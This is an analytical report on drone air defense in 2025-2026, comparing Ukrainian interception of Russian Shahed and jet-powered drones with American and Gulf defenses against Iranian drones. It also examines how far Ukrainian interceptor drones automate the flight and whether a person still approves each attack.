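Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) puts their share at about 56 percent of the 4,943 drones launched in August. The Institute describes the jets as a response to Ukraine's success against propeller-driven drones. Ihor Fedirko, who heads a Ukrainian defense industry association, put the June share at about 15 percent, as Rozouvan reported in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (2026), but 350 of that month's 5,744 drones would be only 6 percent.

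Jet-powered drones are more expensive and harder to build, and Glen thinks this is why the total number of drones fell over the summer. Even so, more drones now get through. In September Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of 2,730 jets, President Volodymyr Zelensky reported. In October it stopped 66 percent of the jets and 89 percent of the conventional Shaheds. Owl Insight's totals for November give rates of 73 percent for jets and 89 percent for everything else. The slower drones thus got through no more often in autumn than in spring, and the jets account for nearly all of the fall in the overall interception rate.

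Ukraine has steadily improved at stopping jet-powered Shaheds. It stopped 77 percent of them in the week of 22–28 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On 6 December, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, claimed a rate of at least 80 percent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). F-16 fighters make 40 percent of these interceptions, he said, and the Air Force is short of air-to-air missiles for them. If the F-16s' share was the same in October, they shot down about 1,100 jet-powered Shaheds that month, or 35 a day.

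Ukraine is also building faster interceptor drones. In August its defense ministry put the first jet-powered one, the Alexa Spatium, into service. It can return and fly again if it finds no target.

Jet-powered drones leave less time to approve a shot as well as to take it, so they make a stronger case for autonomous engagement than the slower drones do. But in these accounts, the Ukrainian officials who describe the problem complain of slow interceptors and a lack of missiles, not of slow approval.

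### What counts as an interception

The interception rate includes drones that defenders shot down or suppressed electronically. A suppressed drone has usually lost its way because of jamming, and the defenders cannot always know where it came down. It may crash in a field or explode in a place that was not a target.

Including decoys in the interception rate makes the defense against attack drones look better than it is. Anokhin counted 886 hits in December 2025, equal to 17 percent of all drones launched but 29 percent of attack drones. If attack drones made all the hits, the defense stopped 71 percent of them. Shooting down an armed decoy still has some value, but a month with more decoys will have a higher interception rate for the same damage.

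In the other direction, some drones that nobody stops miss their targets. Welsch estimates that a quarter of them did so in May 2026.

The figures also come from the defender, which has reasons to look effective to its own citizens and to the allies that supply its weapons. Drapatyi said that Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. His own forces had reported 89 percent for October and 91 percent for all the slower drones, decoys included, in the last full week of November. But the Air Force also publishes its failures. For the night of 7–8 September, it reported stopping 142 of 166 drones and listed hits at 29 locations and falling debris at nine more, according to bne IntelliNews' *Missile War Monitor*. The defense failed to stop the other 24 drones, one cruise missile and an unpublished number of ballistic missiles. The number of locations hit is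 roughly consistent with these losses, which is some reason to trust the rate as a rough guide.

The percentage can improve while more drones get through, because the number that get through also depends on how many Russia launches. If Russia launches *L* drones and Ukraine stops a share *r*, the number not stopped is

*M* = *L* × (1 − *r*).

In October 2025, Russia launched 5,298 drones and Ukraine stopped about 80 percent of them, so 1,077 got through. In May 2026, Russia launched 7,503, or 42 percent more, but Ukraine stopped about 91.5 percent, so about 640 got through, or 41 percent fewer. The number of places hit fell even more, from 979 to 458. If Ukraine had still been stopping 80 percent in May, about 1,500 drones would have got through. It needed to stop about 86 percent to keep the number at October's level. At May's launch numbers, each additional percentage point stops 75 more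 drones a month.

Jets are the opposite case, because more of them reached their targets or crashed near them in October than in September, even though Ukraine's interception rate rose by 11 points. Zelensky's figures for September imply that about 1,230 got through. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) counted 2,688 jets destroyed. At an interception rate of 66 percent, Russia must have launched about 4,070, so nearly 1,400 got through.

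### Damage and deaths

Drones make up most of what Russia launches at Ukrainian cities but cause less than half of the destruction. Welsch measures destructive power by the weight of explosive that the defenders failed to stop. Drones accounted for about 40 percent of that weight in 2025 and 28 percent in July 2026, when the total reached roughly 87 tonnes.

A missile does much more damage than a drone. Ukraine stopped only 28 percent of the 123 ballistic missiles that Russia launched in July, so about 89 got through. Each carried a warhead of 400 to 500 kilograms, for a total of 35 to 45 tonnes. The 640 or so drones that got through carried about 24 tonnes in total.

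Civilian deaths have risen through 2026. Russian attacks killed at least 274 civilians in May, 377 in July and 534 in October. October's toll was 95 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the United Nations. These totals are a poor measure of drone deaths because they cover all weapons, including missiles and the glide bombs that aircraft drop near the front. May had the best drone interception rate in more than a year, but also more civilian casualties than any month in the previous four years.

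Drones also do harm by arriving all day. Russia began daytime strikes in early April 2026. On 20 August a night of bombardment killed 15 people in Kyiv, and drones that kept coming after sunrise killed two more. Around Kharkiv, Russian crews have sent one or two drones at a time for 24 hours straight, apparently to keep the air raid alert going. Attacks this small don't come near saturating a defense, but they keep its crews on duty. Drones hit Kyiv on three consecutive days before the large strike of 28–29 August. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 29, 2026* (2026) judged that Russia was probably trying to exhaust the city's defenders.

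The accumulated damage is clearest in Ukraine's power system, where generating capacity fell to 32 gigawatts after the invasion began in 2022 and was about 12 gigawatts by summer 2026.

### Russia's defense against Ukrainian drones

Russia faces larger raids than Ukraine does. Its defense ministry claimed to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night of 15–16 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones*, 2026) and 1,441 the next night. It claimed more than 1,000 on five nights that month and 15,848 over the whole month, down from 19,105 in October.

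Moscow has several rings of defense. According to the city's mayor, about 600 drones flew toward the region on the night of 15–16 November. He said most came down far from the capital and defenders shot down another 191 as they approached. By his numbers, the outer defenses stopped at most about two-thirds of the drones, leaving the rest to the inner ones.

Nobody can work out an interception rate from these claims. Russia publishes the number of drones it says it destroyed but not the number that got through, and Ukraine doesn't publish how many it launches. Russian officials also tend to describe the effects as minor. On 17 November officials in Bashkortostan, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, said defenders had shot down more than 50 drones and that all the region's plants were working normally. Ukrainian monitoring channels reported several fires at one of them, a large petrochemical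 complex in Salavat, according to Meduza's *More than 1,400 Ukrainian drones attacked Russia and Crimea* (2026).

Other evidence shows many drones get through. Welsch has documented more than 1,500 successful Ukrainian air strikes on Russia and occupied territory since 2023, most of them by drones. He counted as many on Russia and Crimea in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. He attributes this partly to range and better technology, and partly to Ukraine's repeated attacks on Russian radars and missile batteries, which open corridors for later drones. Russia also appears to be running down its stock of missiles for the S-300, one of its main air defense systems.

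## How did American and Gulf forces cope with the same drones?

American and Gulf forces have stopped most of the Shahed-type drones that Iran and its allies have launched at them since October 2023, but their job has been easier than Ukraine's. Army bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan rarely faced more than two drones at once, and in the Red Sea American ships and aircraft shot down about one a day. Iran's 2026 strikes on the Gulf states were closer in scale to Russia's nightly attacks on Ukraine, with hundreds of drones a day at the start. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported stopping 94 percent of the drones it detected in the first ten days. Where accounts describe who fired, it was usually a person rather than an automated system, and the likeliest exceptions are last-second shots at fast missiles.

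### Army bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan

After war broke out between Israel and Hamas in October 2023, militias backed by Iran attacked 13 American bases more than 170 times, mostly with one-way attack drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell studied the 2nd Brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division, which defended eight of those bases. Between 18 October and 7 February, the militias sent about 115 drones at those eight bases, and the brigade shot down 93, or 81 percent. The only fatal drone strike in that period killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan.

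Most of the soldiers who fired at the drones were not air defense specialists. Three sergeants brought down 28 drones between them. Their commander, Col. Scott Wence, let junior officers decide how to respond to a drone and made them take extra training for it.

On the first day, two drones flew at al-Tanf, a garrison in southern Syria. Under its rules, the crew had to see a drone on camera before firing. Approval took too long, and the first drone hit the base. The crew reacted faster to the second and shot it down. To speed up approval, the brigade switched to procedural identification, which kept the officer in the sequence.

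The drones usually came in ones and twos. In the largest attack, five Shahed-136s arrived 15 minutes apart, so the crew could easily deal with them one at a time. If they had arrived together, most of the bases would have been in trouble, because most of their radars gave two minutes of warning, and a crew that needs one minute per drone can stop only two in that time. This calculation supports Pettyjohn and Campbell's expectation that the manual, one-at-a-time process will fail against larger attacks.

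Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend more automation, but the brigade's best base, Al-Asad in western Iraq, gained time with a radar that could detect drones 12 miles away, about six minutes before they arrived. The base stopped 39 in a row, helped by the flat land around it. Soldiers told Pettyjohn and Campbell that detecting drones early was their biggest obstacle. The militias studied the bases with small quadcopters, then flew drones in below 100 feet and along the corridors American aircraft used for landing.

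The brigade also tested prototype weapons that had easily beaten imitation drones in the United States, but every one failed against the real drones. All the successful interceptions came from weapons already in production, including a 20 mm gun and two British systems. Soldiers relied most on the Coyote, a small, ground-launched jet interceptor. Coyotes were so scarce that the brigade moved them between bases almost daily, which was possible only because the attacks were small and nobody was attacking the transport routes. Soldiers who received four 50-kilowatt lasers in 2024 found them cumbersome and ineffective.

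### The Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023 and had made 315 attacks by the end of 2024. American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 drones between November 2023 and January 2025, about as many as Russia launches at Ukraine on one busy night. The full total is higher because the fighting continued until a ceasefire in May 2025.

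About 18 percent of the Houthi attacks did damage, mainly to merchant ships, and none hit an American warship. At first the Houthis sent one or two drones at a time. By early 2024 they were combining drones with anti-ship ballistic missiles, and some of the drones searched an assigned area for a target.

Cmdr. Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer *Carney* said that many engagements lasted "anywhere from 9 to 20 seconds". That fits a missile's approach much better than a Shahed's, because a Shahed covers only 450 to 1,000 metres in that time and a destroyer's radar can normally see a drone tens of kilometres away. Pettyjohn and Campbell connect the figure with a cruise missile that got through a destroyer's outer defenses. The ship's Phalanx, a last-line radar-guided gun, shot the missile down within a mile of the ship.

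### Did the ships fire automatically?

Destroyers have two systems that can fire without a person approving each target. Aegis, which links the ship's radar to its missiles, can be set to engage any track that meets rules the crew entered beforehand. The Phalanx can find, track and fire on a missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Pettyjohn and Campbell do not say which settings the crews used in the Red Sea, so that has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

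The Phalanx shot was probably automatic. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers a mile in about six seconds, too little time for an officer to notice that the outer defenses have failed, check the track and order the gun to fire. Even in a nine-second missile engagement, a person can do little more than approve what the system proposes.

People had a larger part in the rest of the fighting. In one attack the Houthis fired four ballistic missiles without warning at the destroyer *Stockdale*. The ship stopped three and let the fourth go because it was off course, a choice software could also have made, as Iron Dome's does. When a slower weapon appeared eleven minutes later, controllers in radar aircraft guided F-35 fighters from a carrier more than 500 miles away to intercept it. Within a few hours a second salvo arrived, mostly drones and cruise missiles, and another destroyer directed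 Air Force F-16s against it.

Aircraft probably shot down most of the drones in the campaign. The Navy's ships fired about 240 air-defense missiles, enough to leave stocks dangerously low, and they usually fired two at each incoming missile. They also fired 160 shells from their five-inch guns, after a sailor on the destroyer *Mason* experimented with using one against drones. That is too little ammunition to have shot down 480 drones as well as the missiles. Pilots found the drones and fired at them themselves, as they did over Jordan in April 2024.

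Shooting down drones did not end the attacks. The United States and Britain started bombing Houthi launch sites in January 2024, and from March 2025 American aircraft hit more than 1,000 targets in Yemen. The U.S. command reported that within a month drone attacks had fallen 55 percent and ballistic missile launches 69 percent.

### Iran's strikes on the Gulf states

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours Iran had fired at all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), according to Breaking Defense's *‘Nightmare scenario’ for GCC countries, region as Iran unloads drones and missiles* (2026). These countries are much closer to Iran than Israel is. Dubai is roughly 150 kilometres from the Iranian coast, so a Shahed can reach it in under an hour, compared with more than five hours to reach Israel.

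On 3 March the UAE displayed wreckage of familiar types of drone, including the Shahed-136, the Shahed-107 and the jet-powered Shahed-238. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) reports that markings on other debris suggest at least one drone was a Russian-made Geran-2.

CSIS counts 867 Iranian drones and 339 missiles for 1 March, then between 190 and 392 weapons a day through 8 March. The first count probably covers two days, because by 1 March the UAE and Kuwait alone had reported 824 drones since the start of the war. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Iran may have matched Russia's biggest days, of about 700 drones and missiles, for only the first two or three days. The most obvious reason for the fall is that American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran's launchers, stocks and factories throughout.

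A ceasefire on 8 April ended the large raids. Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* adds up what each country had reported by then, with its own estimate for Saudi Arabia:

| Country | Drones | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2,256 | 563 |
| Kuwait | 852 | 369 |
| Saudi Arabia (estimate) | 612 | 68 |
| Bahrain (intercepted only) | 523 | 194 |
| Jordan | 125 | 166 |
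| Qatar | 69 | 196 |

The Saudi figure is the least certain. TRT World had already reported 1,006 drones there by 30 March. Kurdistan24's *Iran Launches Over 7,000 Attacks on Gulf States Since February, Report Says* summarizes a tally by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat of 5,311 drones and 1,716 missiles by early June. The tally's six national totals add up to 291 less than the combined total. The Long War Journal gives the same number for Jordan, so the tally probably includes Jordan.

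### How many got through

The UAE published the most useful figures, though they cover only ten days. By 9 March it had detected 1,440 drones and intercepted 1,359, and the other 81 had fallen inside the country, according to KiprInform's *Gulf states report Iranian missile and drone attacks during US-Israeli air war* (2026).

The earlier counts show that a slightly smaller share of drones got through in the heaviest two days than in the next two. By 1 March, 35 of 541 drones had fallen on UAE territory, or 6.5 percent. *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (Mills, 2026) puts the totals two days later at 57 and 812, so 22 of the 271 drones in between, or 8 percent, had got through. After that the rate improved. Al Arabiya's *Iran’s drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (2026) gives 65 of 941 for 4 March, which means that only 16 of the next 499 drones,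 or 3 percent, fell inside the country. By then fewer drones were arriving each day, and the crews had had practice.

Qatar improved even more, from a worse start. It stopped 24 of its first 39 drones and 23 of the next 24.

These rates may be upper limits. The UAE listed missiles that fell into the sea separately but had no such category for drones, so its 1,359 interceptions may include drones that crashed in the Gulf on their own. Kuwait's running total fell from 384 drones on 3 March to 308 on 9 March. CSIS could not tell whether the Gulf figures include drones that American forces shot down.

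The UAE's interception rate can't be calculated after 9 March because its defense ministry reported only a running total. That total reached 1,977 on 31 March, according to Janes (2026), and 2,256 at the ceasefire. The National's *Live updates* (2026) presents the 2,256 as drones intercepted, while the Long War Journal treats it as all incoming drones. The daily average clearly fell, from 144 drones in the first ten days to 27 in the following month. Between the ceasefire and 10 May the total rose by only nine, to the 2,265 reported in Ata's *UAE air defences intercept two drones launched from Iran today* (2026).

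The region-wide total has the same flaw. In June, the GCC's secretary-general praised Gulf forces for intercepting more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). In November, he told the United Nations that Iran had fired over 7,000 weapons, according to Kossaify's *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations* (2026). The two figures cannot both be exact, because the defenders clearly missed many of the weapons.

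### What the rest destroyed

If each of the 81 drones that fell in the UAE carried 50 kilograms of explosive, together they carried about four tonnes in ten days, a sixth of what Russian drones carried to Ukraine in July 2026. But Gulf airports, refineries and ports are large, expensive and close together. Two drones that came down near Dubai's airport injured four people. In Kuwait, drones and missiles damaged the international airport's radar and fuel storage. In Bahrain, drones and missiles struck a refinery and an office of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and drones hit apartment buildings and a hotel, where they wounded American personnel. Drones also hit ports and fuel tanks in Oman, which is on better terms with Iran than most of its neighbors are.

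Some of the damage came from drones and missiles that defenders had already intercepted. On the last day before the ceasefire took hold, debris from an interception set fire to the Habshan gas complex in Abu Dhabi and injured three people, and the operators shut the complex down. Drone debris also set a fuel tank alight at a Kuwaiti power station and killed a child in a residential area. Debris does less harm over the sea than over a city or a refinery, so Gulf defenders gain a lot by shooting early.

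Attacks have continued on a smaller scale. CENTCOM (2026) announced that American forces shot down five attack drones in and near the Strait of Hormuz in late May. Kuwait reported engaging 24 in one night in June (Vasundharadevi, 2026, *Kuwait engages 24 Iranian drones in latest attack*). On 18 November Iran attacked Kuwait for the first time since September, and Bahrain reported its third attack of the week (Alashray, 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*). The Houthis have opened a front against Saudi Arabia, using drones and missiles that can change direction in flight. By mid-October they had killed at least 19 people, according to Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026).

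### Who fired in the Gulf

CSIS reports that Gulf forces generally kept their Patriot missiles for ballistic and cruise missiles, and used helicopters, jets and short-range ground weapons against drones. The pilots chose their own shots. Much less is public about how the ground crews made decisions, because the ministries' daily statements give only counts. Some short-range systems in UAE service, such as the Russian-made Pantsir, have automatic modes, so a person may not have approved every engagement.

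At least one account describes a Patriot crew at work, during an earlier attack in June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the main American air base in Qatar. In The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*, Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that soldiers outside turn a key that hands control of the missiles to a young lieutenant in a vehicle, who then has about two minutes "to either succeed or fail". Patriot can also launch automatically, and it is unclear from Caine's description whether the lieutenant approved each launch or watched the system make them.

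Some delays in the Gulf arise between governments. Alotaibi (2026), in *The Gulf Arab States Need a Shield Built for Limited Trust*, argues that the region's defenses still too often wait for national permission to act, although missiles and drones cross borders without stopping. Ali Bakir, a professor at Qatar University, told Breaking Defense that coordination among the Gulf states was almost nonexistent in practice. An autonomous gun in one country would not fix this, because it would still lack radar data from neighboring countries.

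Shared tracks also help crews tell friend from enemy. Kuwaiti defenders shot down three American F-15Es by mistake in the first week. Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* that in May the United States approved the emergency sale to Kuwait of a command network to link air defenses, with equipment for identifying friendly aircraft.

### Help from Ukraine

Forces in the Gulf were short of cheap short-range weapons. Kuwait had Patriot batteries around its capital to protect the airport from ballistic missiles, but a defense analyst quoted in The National's *One minute to impact* (2026) said there would always be gaps in the short-range defenses that stop drones. Britain sent Kuwait Rapid Sentry, a short-range air defense system, in March. Ukraine also helped defend the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait is believed to have taken advice from Ukrainian air defense specialists.

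It is hard to measure how much Ukrainian advisers helped. The UAE was already stopping more than 90 percent of the drones in the first four days, too early for outside advisers to have made much difference, and the Gulf totals do not separate interceptions by weapon. Ukraine could offer experience with interceptor drones and a large supply of them. Ukrainian officials reported more than 100,000 produced in 2025, deliveries of nearly 950 a day that December, and a combat success rate above 60 percent.

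Those numbers are enough to estimate what the UAE would have needed. If each interceptor succeeds 60 percent of the time and a crew can try up to three times, it stops

1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 94 percent

of the drones, which is the UAE's reported rate. Since a crew launches a second or third interceptor only after a miss, the average is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 per drone. For 1,440 drones that makes about 2,250 interceptors, or less than three days of Ukraine's December deliveries. The estimate assumes that misses are independent and that there is time for three attempts, which is reasonable for a propeller drone crossing the Gulf and doubtful for a jet-powered one. It also leaves out the pilots, whom the UAE would have had to train or borrow.

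### Slow drones and fast missiles

The same officers and crews often faced drones and missiles in one attack, but they had much less time to respond to the missiles. A radar crew has thirteen minutes to respond to a low-flying Shahed and less than three to respond to a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h. The lieutenant at Al Udeid had two minutes for a whole salvo of ballistic missiles. Navies and armies built automatic modes for such missiles decades before anyone launched a Shahed.

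In the three campaigns, the documented failures against propeller drones began when soldiers saw the drone late, mistook it for a friendly aircraft or a harmless object, or had no suitable weapon at the right base. The clearest case of a slow decision was at Al-Tanf, where a new identification rule was enough to speed up the process.

In a large raid, though, an officer has to split that time among many drones. If 40 Shaheds appear on one officer's screen together, thirteen minutes leaves about 20 seconds for each, the upper end of the range Robertson gave for engagements in the Red Sea. None of the American bases faced such a raid. The UAE must have come closer on the first two days, when it counted 541 drones, but it has not published how close together they arrived or how many officers shared the work.

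## How much of a Ukrainian drone interception is automated?

A pilot flies most Ukrainian interceptor drones by camera from launch to impact. On some models, software can find the Shahed in the camera image and steer the final approach. One system, which Ukraine tested in combat near Kharkiv in 2026, also flies itself to the target. The government describes it as 95 percent automated, but that figure covers only the flying, and the operator still picks the Shahed and orders the attack. No official or company has clearly described an interceptor drone in service that attacks without such an order.

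### Flying an interceptor by hand

Interceptor drones became important when Shaheds began to fly higher. Mobile fire groups can hit drones effectively only up to an altitude of about one kilometre, the Air Force's spokesman told the German broadcaster DW. Russia began sending Shaheds across the front at two to three kilometres, and the fire groups often had to let them pass, according to the 7th Air Assault Corps. Soon after the corps got interceptor drones, they shot down 9 of 16 Shaheds in a month.

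The Sting, a small quadcopter made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, is a typical hand-flown interceptor. It reaches 340 km/h, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. An interception begins with a track from radar or microphones. The crew launches the Sting toward the track, and the pilot, wearing video goggles, flies it up to the Shahed's height and searches for the target through the drone's camera. The pilot then flies the Sting into the Shahed and sets off the explosive with a trigger, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026).

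The length of an interception flight depends largely on where the Shahed is and which way it is heading. If it is ten kilometres away and flying toward the crew at 185 km/h, the Sting closes on it at 525 km/h and reaches it in a little over a minute. If it has already passed and is five kilometres ahead, the Sting gains on it at only 155 km/h and needs almost two minutes. Climbing, searching and lining up add time in both cases, so a flight probably takes a few minutes, during which the pilot can't deal with any other drone.

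Pilots of interceptor drones often miss their targets. President Zelensky put the drones' average success rate at 68 percent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026).

DroneXL gives a much higher rate, 95 percent, for Merops, an American interceptor that Ukraine also uses. But a pilot first guides the Merops to within sight of the target, and the 95 percent seems to cover only what happens after that. If pilots found the Shahed on 70 percent of flights and the drone then hit it 95 percent of the time, 67 percent of flights would succeed, about the same as Zelensky's average.

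### The share of all interceptions

Interceptor drones were making about 30 percent of Ukraine's interceptions in February 2026. In May, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, said that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. That month Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of Brave1, the government's program for defense start-ups, told TWZ that interceptors were destroying most Shaheds (*Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*).

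These officials were promoting an industry that hopes to export, but their numbers roughly agree with one another. Doubling a share of about 30 percent gives about 60. Harasym and colleagues report that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. If that figure covers only May, it is 51 percent of the roughly 6,900 drones Ukraine stopped that month. The figure would be too low as a total for the year, since 30 percent of February's interceptions alone is about 1,300.

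The majority in May came almost entirely from propeller-driven drones. F-16s do much of the work against the jet-powered ones.

### Software for the last stretch

Terminal guidance takes over when the interceptor is close enough for its camera to see the target. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, demonstrated this to the *New York Times* with its P1-SUN interceptor and a light replica of a Shahed, according to DroneXL's summary of the report. The pilot launched the interceptor and flew it toward the replica. The onboard software detected the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen. When the shape was clear, the pilot ordered the software to follow it, then let go of the controls. The interceptor steered itself from there, and the pilot pressed a final button to send it in for the strike.

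SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. Between November 2025 and June 2026, its interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones, out of thousands of interceptions overall. If "dozens" means fewer than 100 and "thousands" at least 2,000, the software helped with less than 5 percent of interceptions. This count is from one company, and Ukraine has more than 150 that make interceptors. Merops drones also steer themselves at the end of their flight, so the national share may be higher.

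Terminal guidance doesn't free much of the pilot's time. Software on Ukrainian drones could recognize equipment on the ground from about one kilometre on average in combat, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers the period to the end of 2024. If it recognizes a Shahed from the same distance, an interceptor chasing at 300 km/h closes the gap in about 31 seconds. The pilot still has to fly the first few minutes. A sergeant who leads an anti-drone platoon told the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media that the harder problem was getting the interceptor into a position from which terminal guidance can work.

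### The system tested near Kharkiv

MaXon Systems, a start-up in Kyiv, built its interceptor to automate the earlier part of the flight as well. The small fixed-wing drone carries a one-kilogram warhead and works within about 30 kilometres of its launch site. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) describes the sequence, based on Defender Media's interview with the company's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev.

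The operator presses a button, and the interceptor takes off, climbs to a set height and waits. It can stay in the air for up to 70 minutes. The operator selects an incoming drone from radar data on a screen and presses Start, and the interceptor flies to it on autopilot, navigating by radio beacons and onboard sensors instead of satellites. Near the target, software from a Dutch company recognizes the Shahed in the camera image and steers the interceptor into it. The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to Brave1.

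Unlike a missile launch, takeoff does not commit the operator to an attack. The operator decides to attack a particular Shahed by selecting it and pressing Start, several minutes before impact if the Shahed is far away. After that, the operator only supervises. This report classifies the engagement as having human approval.

| Step | Flown by hand | With terminal guidance | MaXon |
|---|---|---|---|
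| Launch | Crew | Crew | Operator presses a button |
| Choosing the Shahed | Crew | Crew | Operator, on a screen |
| Ordering the attack | Pilot | Pilot | Operator presses Start |
| Flying to it | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Finding it on camera | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Steering the last stretch | Pilot | Software | Software |

DroneXL dates MaXon's first confirmed combat interceptions to 8 June 2026, the day Fedorov announced them. The first interceptions probably happened earlier, because Brave1 had reported successful combat trials on 22 May.

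### What does the 95 percent count?

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote in *Next-generation interceptors* that the technology automates 95 percent of the full cycle, from launching the drone to destroying the Shahed. It did not say what the 95 percent is a share of, and at least three possible interpretations lead to very different numbers.

The figure is plausible as a share of time, because the remaining 5 percent of a ten-minute flight is 30 seconds, which is plenty for selecting a target and pressing two buttons. As a share of the steps in the table, it would be far too high, because software does only three of the six. Dividing the flight into more steps could give a higher share, but the result would depend on how the flight was divided.

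Defence Blog reports "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions" in the Kharkiv test, with pilots making only minor corrections. This could mean that at least nine in ten flights needed no help, or that software did at least nine-tenths of the work on each flight. Solntsev spoke of "several" confirmed kills, but a rate between 90 and 95 percent requires at least ten flights, so the figure either describes the work on each flight or includes flights that didn't end in a kill.

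None of these readings measures how much of the decision to attack is automated. In the ministry's account, the operator tracks the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. A system could automate 99 percent of the flight and leave that whole decision to a person, or automate very little of the flight and fire without human approval, as an old radar-guided gun on a warship can.

### Reports of interceptors that need no human decision

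Some press reports went further than the ministry. TechRadar's *First UAVs that can stalk and kill Russian Shahed drones autonomously* says the interceptors destroy Shaheds "without human controls", but two lines later says that a human picks the target. Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers and found that Ukrainians often use the word for any unmanned weapon that can navigate or track by itself. At the end of 2024, CSIS found no truly autonomous weapons in the war, and people still made the engagement decisions.

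Hrytseniuk told TWZ that when Ukraine uses AI, it sometimes keeps a "human in the loop", meaning the weapon must wait for a person's decision. Mostly it keeps a "human on the loop", who can arm the weapon, disarm it or cancel. He said the second arrangement hits many more Shaheds because it is faster, but he gave no numbers.

Hrytseniuk could have meant that interceptors already choose their own targets while someone watches. More likely, he meant that nobody has to confirm the attack again at the end of the flight. The MaXon system, which his organization sponsors, works this way. UNITED24 Media calls the operator's power to cancel a MaXon attack a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard, but Hrytseniuk used that label for the opposite arrangement. SkyFall's pilot, by contrast, presses a strike button in the last seconds. Removing that step would save time when there is least to spare, and a person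 would still have chosen the target.

Hrytseniuk also said in the interview that Ukraine uses interceptors over the Black Sea that resemble small planes and fly for hours, and "when they find a Shahed, they destroy it". He did not say whether the software or a pilot watching the video decides to attack. Even if the software does, these aircraft are, by his account, one of many types, and Brave1 has said it wants to keep people in control of targets.

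SkyFall is also testing a system that launches interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack, which would remove the first human step in the table. The engagement would be autonomous only if the interceptor could then attack without an order. According to Shevchenko's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat 'Shaheds'*, the stated purpose is to let one operator oversee several missions at once.

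### One operator and several interceptors

A hand-flown interceptor occupies its pilot for the whole flight, so a crew can fight only one Shahed at a time. Automating the flight would let the operator send a second interceptor at another Shahed while the first is still on its way. MaXon designed its system for this. Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (February 2026) describes a remote command post that sends several interceptors against several targets in parallel.

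Solntsev told Defender Media that, as of June, the company was still working toward having one operator run launch stations in different places, with the crew tens or hundreds of kilometres away. He compared this to a Patriot battery, in which one command center controls several launchers. The company could then add launchers without adding a pilot for each.

Brave1 has companies working on two ways to use several interceptors at once. In one, a person controls them all from a single station. In the other, the interceptors exchange data and coordinate their attacks among themselves, which would make them a swarm in the strict sense. Brave1 considers the single station much closer to use in combat. It also wants to improve guidance until one interceptor reliably destroys one Shahed. Compared with the average success rate Zelensky gave, that would take about a third fewer interceptors.

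### Automated gun turrets

An automated turret uses motors to point a machine gun while software tracks the target through a camera or radar. Its main benefit is in working out how far ahead of the target to aim. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes about a second and a half to travel a kilometre, and in that time a propeller-driven Shahed flying across the line of fire moves 77 metres and a jet-powered one at 500 km/h moves 208 metres. Software can calculate this distance from a good track, while a soldier with a searchlight has to guess it.

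Faster drones can also cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone would cut a minute to about 22 seconds, so in the six-second cases crews must also be noticing the drone late. A turret that receives a radar track could already be pointing the right way when the drone arrives.

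Ukraine has published much less about turrets than about interceptor drones. Ukrainian companies make small modules, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that fit turrets on ground robots. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports the 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade's announcement that it used a ground robot to shoot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November 2026. But a robot isn't necessarily automated. When Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi in December 2024 using only robots and drones, some with machine guns, people operated all of them remotely.

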